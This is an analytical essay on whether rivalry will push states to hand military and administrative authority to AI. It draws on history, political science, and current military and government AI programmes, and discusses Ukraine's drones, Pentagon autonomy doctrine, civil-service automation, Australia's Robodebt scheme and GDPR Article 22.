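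People gain power from being needed only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, which they usually have to do together. Weber pointed out that if being needed were enough, slaves would have held power wherever the economy depended on their labour. Slave soldiers, who had weapons and their own units, did seize power in Egypt in 1250. Johnson and Balla, in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, similarly find that French tax contractors managed to organize and restrain the king, while organizing was too difficult for Ottoman ones. So AI could reduce citizens' leverage long before it replaces their work, if it helps a government stop them from organizing.

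### Armies and votes

The argument also depends on whether mass armies won people the vote. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, don't test this, but they show when mass armies emerged, using the sizes of 13 great powers' armies from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a large army soon ate all the food nearby, and an army of millions would have starved. Armies grew markedly after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, as guided missiles improved. There was no general jump in army size after the French Revolution. The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles, since governments mostly built more track for reasons other than an expected war.

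Some extensions of the vote fit these dates. Sweden introduced universal conscription in 1901, reformers campaigned for "one man, one vote, one rifle", and most men gained the vote in 1909. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. But Prussia had universal service from 1814 and kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich until 1918. French men gained the vote in 1848, more than two decades before universal service. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

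Democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America, and parts of East Asia and eastern Europe in the 25 years after 1970, while the United States and several other countries ended conscription. If democracy had depended on mass armies, it should have retreated when they shrank. Military service probably helped particular groups win rights at particular moments, but people kept those rights when their governments no longer needed them as soldiers. This is only partly reassuring, because governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about all of these forms of dependence ending at once.

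*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives weapons a larger role. It argues that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy and that guns shifted the advantage to whoever could mobilize large numbers of ordinary people. Drones and robot soldiers could shift it back, because they would obey orders that human soldiers refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the monarchy fell within a week. Robot soldiers that worked as their commanders intended would not have mutinied.

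Readers of the essay raised three good objections. One pointed out that pikes and guns had beaten cavalry by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Another thought power goes to fighters who are not only numerous but also skilled and prosperous enough to organize, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, which agrees better with Weber's remark about slaves. A third argued that rulers will always need some consent, because a hostile population can deny an occupier the use of its mines and factories, however many robots the occupier has. This reader conceded an exception for a ruler willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Human soldiers have carried out such orders too, but if the economy could run without those inhabitants, the ruler would lose one of the main reasons not to give them.

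### Living on AI as others live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state with a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its subjects have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. Kulveit and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't test it, but political scientists have argued about oil and democracy for more than 20 years.

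Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships anyway. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies kept much of the profit for most of that period. When they looked separately at the years after the nationalizations of the 1970s, they found that oil did harm democracy.

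The reply is fairly convincing, and it means that much depends on who owns the AI systems. If governments own the systems that produce most of the income, the comparison with oil is close. If private firms own them, the government has to tax those firms and may bargain with a few executives instead of millions of workers. Citizens who own shares in the firms would keep some influence, though less if a few people held most of the shares.

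Oil also seems more likely to keep dictators in office than to destroy established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less reason to fear that voters will tax them. These findings make it doubtful that a democracy would collapse just because its revenue came from AI.

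But the ruler of an oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and has to worry about what they think of him. AI could provide the force as well as the money, so the experience of oil states may understate the danger. It might also overstate the danger, because a country can pump oil during a general strike, whereas an AI economy would depend on power stations, imported chips and, for some time at least, the people who maintain them.

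### Software from abroad

Rulers who built a bureaucracy gained trained people and working institutions of their own. A government that rents an AI system from a foreign firm may get the same results without building the institutions. Queralt's work on foreign loans gives reason for concern, because governments that could borrow abroad for a war did not build up their tax systems.

China's Maritime Customs Service is a closer parallel. From 1854 foreigners collected customs duties at Shanghai on behalf of the Qing government, and the arrangement spread to other ports. An Irishman, Robert Hart, ran the service from 1863 to 1911. It was honest by the standards of the time and brought in growing revenue, so by one measure it increased the state's capacity. But China didn't fully control it. Foreigners held nearly all the senior posts, and foreign creditors came to rely on the income. When revolution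 broke out in 1911, foreign banks took custody of the money.

Johnson and Koyama's model of tax contractors gives some idea of what such dependence might cost. When a king bargains with a single group of contractors, he can threaten to collect the tax himself. In the model, the two sides split the gain from using the contractors equally, so the king gets the average of what they could raise and what he could raise without them. Suppose a foreign firm's system could raise £100 million for Marn, after running costs, and Marn's own officials could raise £60 million. Marn keeps £80 million and the firm gets £20 million. If Marn then dismisses most of its officials and can raise only £20 million alone, its share falls to £60 million at the next negotiation, which is what its original staff could have raised without the software.

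Competition between suppliers would improve Marn's terms, as an auction did for Elizabeth. A government could also run an openly available model on its own computers, which would make it harder for a foreign firm or government to switch the system off. The government would still need people who could maintain the model and recognize its mistakes. A state that keeps such people probably gains capacity of its own, even if it buys foreign software.

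### What carries over

The history of bureaucratization gives fairly good reason to expect rulers to replace their intermediaries when they find agents who bring in more money or obey better. But kings preferred commissaries to nobles largely because commissaries could be dismissed. The same motive would lead a government to use AI systems only as long as it believed it could control them, and to keep officials in charge of any work where the systems proved disobedient or served their supplier. So this precedent is stronger evidence for automation than for giving up authority.

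The analogy also suggests that governments will need to put their records and rules in order before they can automate much, and that they will find it hard to go back once the old staff have gone. It gives no reason to think that citizens will gain rights, because their past gains came from the state's need for people, which AI might reduce. It also doesn't show that states must automate quickly. France kept its tax contractors and remained a great power for more than a century after England had dismissed its own, although Johnson and Koyama think the French contractors helped cause the fiscal crisis that led to the Revolution.

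## Is military rivalry moving command decisions to AI?

If rivalry forces states to give up human authority anywhere, it should do so in their armed forces, where a slow decision can get people killed the same day. By late 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine were all using AI for military work. As far as outsiders can tell, most of it sorts intelligence, proposes targets or steers a weapon towards a target a person has chosen. People still choose most of the targets, but some have little time to consider each one and rely heavily on what the AI shows them.

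### What AI does in four armed forces

The best-documented American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone video. It now shows satellite images, video and other intelligence on one screen, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that in one army corps's exercises, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officers still approved the targets, so Maven's role there was advisory.

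American planners expect to go further. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine, which it has not released. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor, whereas today humans initiate them. The Joint Staff adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

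A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. This can be true only if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons, such as the Phalanx guns that protect American warships from missiles.

Outsiders know much less about China. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The claim is about a simulation and doesn't show that the plans were good or that a Chinese commander uses them.

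The evidence on Russia comes largely from wreckage. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using an American-designed processor. Investigators can learn from a captured computer what a drone might do, but not how often its crews let it choose targets.

| | Finding and proposing targets | Planning | Guiding weapons |
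|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Advises | Advises; AI agents in development | Acts on approval; some defensive weapons act without case-by-case approval |
| **China** | Probably advises | Research and simulations | Unclear |
| **Russia** | Probably advises | Little public evidence | Acts on approval; the V2U may act without it |
| **Ukraine** | Advises | Advises | Mostly acts on approval |

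These placings are rough. Armies keep secrets, and as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

People can also approve a machine's recommendations with very little scrutiny. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The Israeli army replied that the system was only a database and that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they came close to leaving the decision to a system whose formal role was to advise.

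### Ukraine's last 500 metres

The small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine carry a camera and an explosive charge, and a pilot some kilometres away flies each one into its target by radio. The link usually fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or comes close to a jammer. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. They had reported in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month.

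Engineers responded by automating the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still clear, and a small computer on the drone then follows that part of the image and steers. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that automated guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

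Figures like these often come from people who build or use the drones, so they may be too favourable. But even a smaller improvement could pay for itself. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 30 per cent of the time, the middle of the range implied by Watling and Reynolds's estimate. Each hit then costs about $1,670. If guidance adds $100 to the price of each drone, it lowers the cost per hit once the success rate passes 36 per cent. At 75 per cent, a hit costs $800.

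But the price of the computer matters a great deal. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. With such a kit the same drone costs $2,000, and at a 75 per cent hit rate each hit costs about $2,670, more than without the kit. This helps to explain why adoption began slowly. Bondar's figures for 2024 show about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equivalent to 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine produced.

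In 2024 Russian troops began using another way to beat jamming: drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until the drone hits. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag, yet Ukrainian manufacturers were making their own versions in quantity within about a year. Jamming put both armies under intense pressure to change their drones, and one of the most successful changes kept a person in control until the drone hit.

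The two sides have copied each other's organizations almost as fast. Ukraine set up a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024. Russia's defence minister announced a similar branch that December, and it existed by November 2025, some 17 months after Ukraine's. South America's armies took decades to bring in foreign missions. Russian and Ukrainian units fight each other every day and can take apart enemy equipment that lands near them, and a unit that falls behind may lose its position within weeks. Countries at peace have less information about their rivals and less urgency to copy them.

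Human pilots and commanders have kept most of the decisions about what to attack. Bondar found that Ukraine had automated separate functions, such as navigation and recognizing vehicles, rather than whole missions. Its defence ministry says that software called Avengers spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video, but people decide what to do about them. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. Ukraine's security service said that if a drone lost its signal, AI took over and flew it along a planned route.

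There may be exceptions. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had attacked on a small scale without human oversight. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. Even ordinary terminal guidance changes the pilot's authority somewhat, because a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

### Reasons for automating besides the rival

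China and the United States both cite competition when they explain their military AI. China's 2019 defence white paper lists "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" among the country's military risks, and says intelligent warfare is approaching. In the American strategy, a memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judges moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The Joint Staff's doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it, also gives adversaries' AI as a reason for possible full autonomy.

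These documents are good evidence of what governments believe, or at least want their armed forces to believe. But neither government cites a case in which a state lost by keeping people in charge, so the documents are poor evidence that a state would. Each government can also point to the other's programme as proof of the danger, whether or not that programme works.

Cost also explains a good deal. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to a planning memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). An army loses this exchange when it fires a Patriot missile costing about $4 million at an attack drone costing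 perhaps $40,000. Rivalry makes that ratio matter, but an army can improve it with cheaper weapons that people still control. Autonomy saves money mainly when pilots become the scarce resource, because it lets one person direct many drones.

Ukraine is short of pilots and soldiers, and in 2024 it lowered its age of conscription from 27 to 25. Bondar describes taking soldiers out of direct combat as a central aim of Ukraine's programme. A shortage of soldiers explains the United States' push for autonomy less well. The US Army missed its recruiting target by about 15,000 in 2022 but met its targets in 2024 and 2025, before the latest push began.

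Chinese leaders have a motive closer to that of kings who replaced nobles with commissaries. China last fought a major war in 1979, and its military press has long complained of the "five incapables", a list of things some commanders can't do, such as judge a situation or make an operational decision. A machine that advises such officers could make up for their inexperience. It could also let Communist Party leaders watch them more closely, which would be attractive even without an American threat.

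The companies that supply AI have interests of their own. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) recount how American technology companies moved into military work. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to provide their models for national security, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons. That June, four Silicon Valley executives became lieutenant colonels in the US Army. Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions about going to war, partly because states feel they need to stay ahead of their adversaries. They distinguish systems that advise leaders from automated self-defence, in which a machine could in effect start a war, for example by answering a cyberattack. Their evidence for advisory systems is much stronger, since contractors have reportedly tested programs that predict an enemy's attacks.

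The Pentagon has at least promised to test suppliers' claims. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports a letter from the new command's two organizers, who say the command will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. They give no date for the tests. The promise is important, if kept, because SAGE kept its reputation for years without such a test.

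The new command would also create careers that depend on autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that the organizers' memo directs the services to set up career fields for robotics, and that the organizers aim to have a first working version of the command by October 2027. The command is still only a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Army has meanwhile ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats, which it wants to field by fiscal year 2028.

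Lawyers who review weapons keep their authority but are already under pressure to work faster. A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed in September 2026, asks for legal reviews within 10 days and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these defences.

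### Lindsay's case against automated war

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war lacks the conditions that make AI succeed in business. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which includes identifying a tank in a picture. Judgment means deciding which outcomes to prefer. A program can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

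Good data and clear judgment therefore become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and both depend on institutions. A ride-hailing company has standard maps, data from millions of past trips, and customers who agree on what a successful trip is. In war, the enemy hides and lies, each campaign differs from the last, and even officers on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

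Lindsay examines eight conditions for successful machine learning set out by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in combat. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning that need common sense, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. The need for a slowly changing problem is especially awkward for enthusiasts, because if AI speeds up war, it also speeds up the changes that make its training data obsolete.

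He draws on a warning by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. Engineers had repaired other military software in the field, even in the backs of trucks in Vietnam, but a missile war might last only 30 to 90 minutes.

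Lindsay expected armed forces to succeed in automating work they had already made routine, as in supply, personnel, medicine and some intelligence analysis. He also thought that relying more on AI would make them rely more on people.

Evidence from Ukraine fits his conditions for AI to succeed better than his pessimism about meeting them. Steering towards a marked vehicle is a narrow problem with clear feedback, so his theory would allow for its success. But he expected data to be scarce, and the long war has supplied a great deal. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022, or about 228 years. Data is scarcer for countries at peace. Sam Bresnick, another Georgetown researcher, read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts complaining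 about a lack of good military data.

Ukraine has also built something like the agreed goals that Lindsay thought war lacked. Its drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on new equipment. The government can steer the pilots by changing the points for each kind of target, rather as Qin rewarded soldiers for enemy heads. The scheme defines success for the crews and also produces labelled video. But it measures only what a camera can record, so the government can't use it to judge whether holding a particular town is worth the losses.

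Enemy action still makes the data unreliable, as Lindsay predicted. In 2024 Russian crews began welding large metal shells over their tanks to protect them from drones. Some no longer looked like tanks, and a program trained on ordinary tanks could easily miss them. Maven's 20 operators seem to count against his claim about people, but that comparison comes from exercises and leaves out the engineers who maintain the software.

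Lindsay's account of AI is the most dated part of his argument. In 2023 he could describe it as automated prediction that handled long chains of reasoning poorly. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it was building a network of AI agents for commanders, while keeping human judgment central to every targeting decision. These agents may well overcome some of the technical limits he described. No public evidence yet shows that they plan real operations well, and greater skill wouldn't determine what a war is for or how many civilian deaths a government will accept.

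### What the present limits bind

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

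The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about any change, but Congress doesn't have to agree. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

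Trump's memorandum tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but it also aims to keep government officials in control of it. It requires systems that respect the chain of command and tries to stop suppliers from limiting what the government does. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the government relies on. This followed a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Hegseth insisted on being able to use the models for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful, and that Anthropic sued after the government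 moved against it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no legal force and does not provide for inspections. It covers only the decision itself, so either country could still automate its warning systems or the advice its president receives. A system like the Soviet Perimeter, which by most accounts left the launch to a human crew, would probably satisfy it.

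The United States and China announced a regular AI dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026. Axios reported that the dialogue would come with a channel for discussing AI incidents. Talking may prevent a misunderstanding, but the announcement doesn't oblige either country to keep a person involved in any military decision.

The United Nations talks could eventually produce law. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of experts two years to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate one. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus,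 and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that oppose starting work on binding rules now.

Until then, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties do bind states, but they don't set how much of the work a person must do.

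LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine took this position even though it faces a more immediate military threat than any of the three opponents Khaama Press names. It may have given up little by doing so, since Russia was likely to block a binding mandate anyway.

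## Are governments automating their administration, and is rivalry the reason?

No enemy can punish a tax office within the hour, as one can punish an army, so if rivalry is moving civil administration to AI, it has to work through budgets and the plans of political leaders. Most governments now use AI somewhere in their administration. The figures with the broadest coverage are in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which covers 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2023–24, 31 of them used AI for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in making policy. Governments most commonly used generative AI to help officials draft text and find information.

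A country counts as a user even if it has only one such project, so these figures measure how many governments use AI, not how much they use it. Many of the projects have never got past the pilot stage, as the OECD (2025) had already reported.

### Four governments

The United States government lists its civilian uses of AI every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 in 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 105 per cent because it starts from a lower figure for 2024. Better reporting explains some of the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 without much change in practice, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

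Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not yet started. Agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects, though an official may still sign it. Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already running.

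Automation has gone furthest in some routine services. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million phone calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before. These figures come from an inspector general's audit described in Fox News' *OIG report shows major turnaround*. The systems let callers complete common tasks without a clerk, but about 25 million calls that year ended without any service.

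The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan. In 2026 its cabinet decided to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. But the first four federal agents, presented in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, mostly assist staff, for example by checking tax data or finding information for those who deal with the public.

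Some local services in the UAE go further. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a platform in Abu Dhabi that renews certain licences before the holder asks. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of the 16 rely on the same framework for reconciling payments. Licence renewal is also easy to automate, because the applicant usually either meets the conditions or doesn't. All these figures come from the government, and its two-year plan runs until 2028, so nobody can yet say whether it will carry the plan out.

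Estonia requires its agencies to register their uses of AI, and the OECD counts almost 170 uses in nearly 60 institutions. Estonia's farm-subsidy agency uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their grassland, and inspectors follow up the doubtful cases. The unemployment office has a model that estimates how likely a jobseeker is to stay out of work, but caseworkers decide what help to offer. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no such project.

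The Futian district of Shenzhen, China, announced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025. According to Chinese press reports, they handled 240 kinds of task, such as checking the format of documents and passing residents' requests to the right office, and each had a human guardian who was responsible for its work. Local officials have reason to impress Beijing, so such announcements are weak evidence of how much the systems do. China's Supreme People's Court decided in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not rule in their place, however advanced it becomes.

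### Do threatened states move first?

If danger from abroad drives governments to adopt AI, exposed states should be ahead of safe ones. The OECD names seven countries that use AI in all four areas it asked about (internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight): Chile, Estonia, France, Korea, Latvia, Luxembourg and Norway. Four of the seven border Russia or North Korea.

A rough test is to count Israel and the seven surveyed countries that share a land border with Russia or North Korea as the exposed states. Four of these eight use AI in all four areas, compared with three of the other 28. Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. If Japan, Greece and Türkiye also count as exposed, because each distrusts a neighbour, the figures become 4 of 11 and 3 of 25, and the probability rises to about 11 per cent.

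There may be a connection, but it is fragile and has other possible explanations. Four of the seven leaders have fewer than six million people, and a small state has to provide most of the same services as a large one with far fewer officials. Estonia has feared Russia since it regained independence in 1991, but it also had little money and only about 1.5 million people when it began to put its administration online, so either fear or limited resources could explain why it did so.

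The threat explanation also predicts that defence offices will adopt AI before others. The American list can't be used to test this, because it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, selected Defense and Homeland Security for review because they were relatively mature in buying AI, which fits the prediction. Among the civilian agencies, though, the health department and NASA report the most uses, followed by the Department of Veterans Affairs.

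### Savings, staff, prestige and control

Governments mostly explain their plans by saying that AI will save time and money, and there are some impressive examples. The OECD reports that a Brazilian system called Alice checked nearly 191,000 public purchases for signs of fraud and waste in 2023, and cut the time an audit took from 400 days to eight.

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a broader estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could automate 84 per cent of repetitive transactions in British public services and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. That saving is small for a civil service of about half a million, and it rests on an assumption. The institute's researchers counted about 143 million complex transactions a year and assumed that AI would save one minute on each, which makes about 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 people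 working 2,000 hours each. The true saving could be far larger or smaller. Half of the governments surveyed by the OECD said they adopt AI on evidence of potential savings or efficiency, but only 10 of the 36 had measured the effect of any single use.

Staff shortages also push governments towards automation. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* gives the example of courts with large backlogs. At the US Social Security Administration, the government created much of the shortage itself. The agency's leaders aimed to reduce staff by 7,000, and by June 2025 field offices had 13 per cent fewer staff than in October 2024, while the agency handled 65 per cent more calls. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) attributes the extra calls largely to a new law on benefits. Rivalry with other states had little to do with any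 of this.

The UAE talks about competing with other countries, but mainly for rank. Its prime minister said it would be the first government in the world to use agentic AI on such a scale. Its AI minister said that early adopters would lead governance and competitiveness indexes, and that others risked a "widening capability gap". This resembles states copying armies they admired more than states preparing for war. The UAE does face military danger, however, and Houthi forces from Yemen attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones in January 2022.

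Some leaders also want to control their own officials. FedScoop describes two tools at an American agency for children and families that search job descriptions and grants for anything that conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Kings sent commissaries into the provinces for a similar purpose. Suppliers can also prompt agencies to adopt AI, since GAO found that companies had sometimes brought it to agencies that had not asked for it.

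None of these surveys and audits separates rivalry from other motives for automating. To do that, researchers would need to know what each agency automated, when, and what its officials still decide, along with its budget and unfilled posts. They would also need a sudden change in threat that affected some countries more than others. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, caused much more alarm in Finland than in Portugal, while both countries could later buy the same AI. Suppose the share of benefit decisions that machines make alone then rose from 10 to 30 per cent in Finland and from 10 to 22 per cent in Portugal. If budgets and staffing had changed in the same way in both, the extra eight points would be a reasonable estimate of the threat's effect. Comparing defence offices with civilian ones in each country would make the estimate more reliable.

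### How Australia's Robodebt worked, and how it ended

Australia's Robodebt scheme, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, sought to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. The government expected it to save more than A$1 billion. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The program spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

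A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The program would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had correctly reported no income. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 (a simplified rule), she would appear to owe A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 in all.

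Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the department used the averaged figure. The department increased these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method probably had no basis in law. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal rejected it in individual cases, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It gave up only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid.

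Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

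Robodebt used simple arithmetic. A present-day AI system might well avoid its particular mistake by reading payslips, recognising that casual work is irregular and asking the student what had happened. But the program did what its designers intended. Officials had chosen an unlawful method, removed the checks that would have exposed it and ignored the warnings. Officials could do the same with a more capable system.

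Modern AI could, in one respect, make such a failure harder to end. Robodebt made the same error for everyone, so lawyers could explain it in a sentence and bring one case on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people. A language model might make a different error in each claimant's case and give a plausible explanation for each decision, so the victims might have to fight their cases one at a time.

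### What European law allows

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions necessary for a contract. The important exception for governments allows EU or national law to authorise such decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. Germany, for example, has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 2017.

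Having a clerk sign off on an automated decision doesn't necessarily exempt it from the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies on it heavily. A welfare program's automated recommendation would probably also count as a decision if the office nearly always followed it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change would give up a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among the member states left the change out. The wider package of GDPR amendments was still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026), so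 the original Article 22 still applied.

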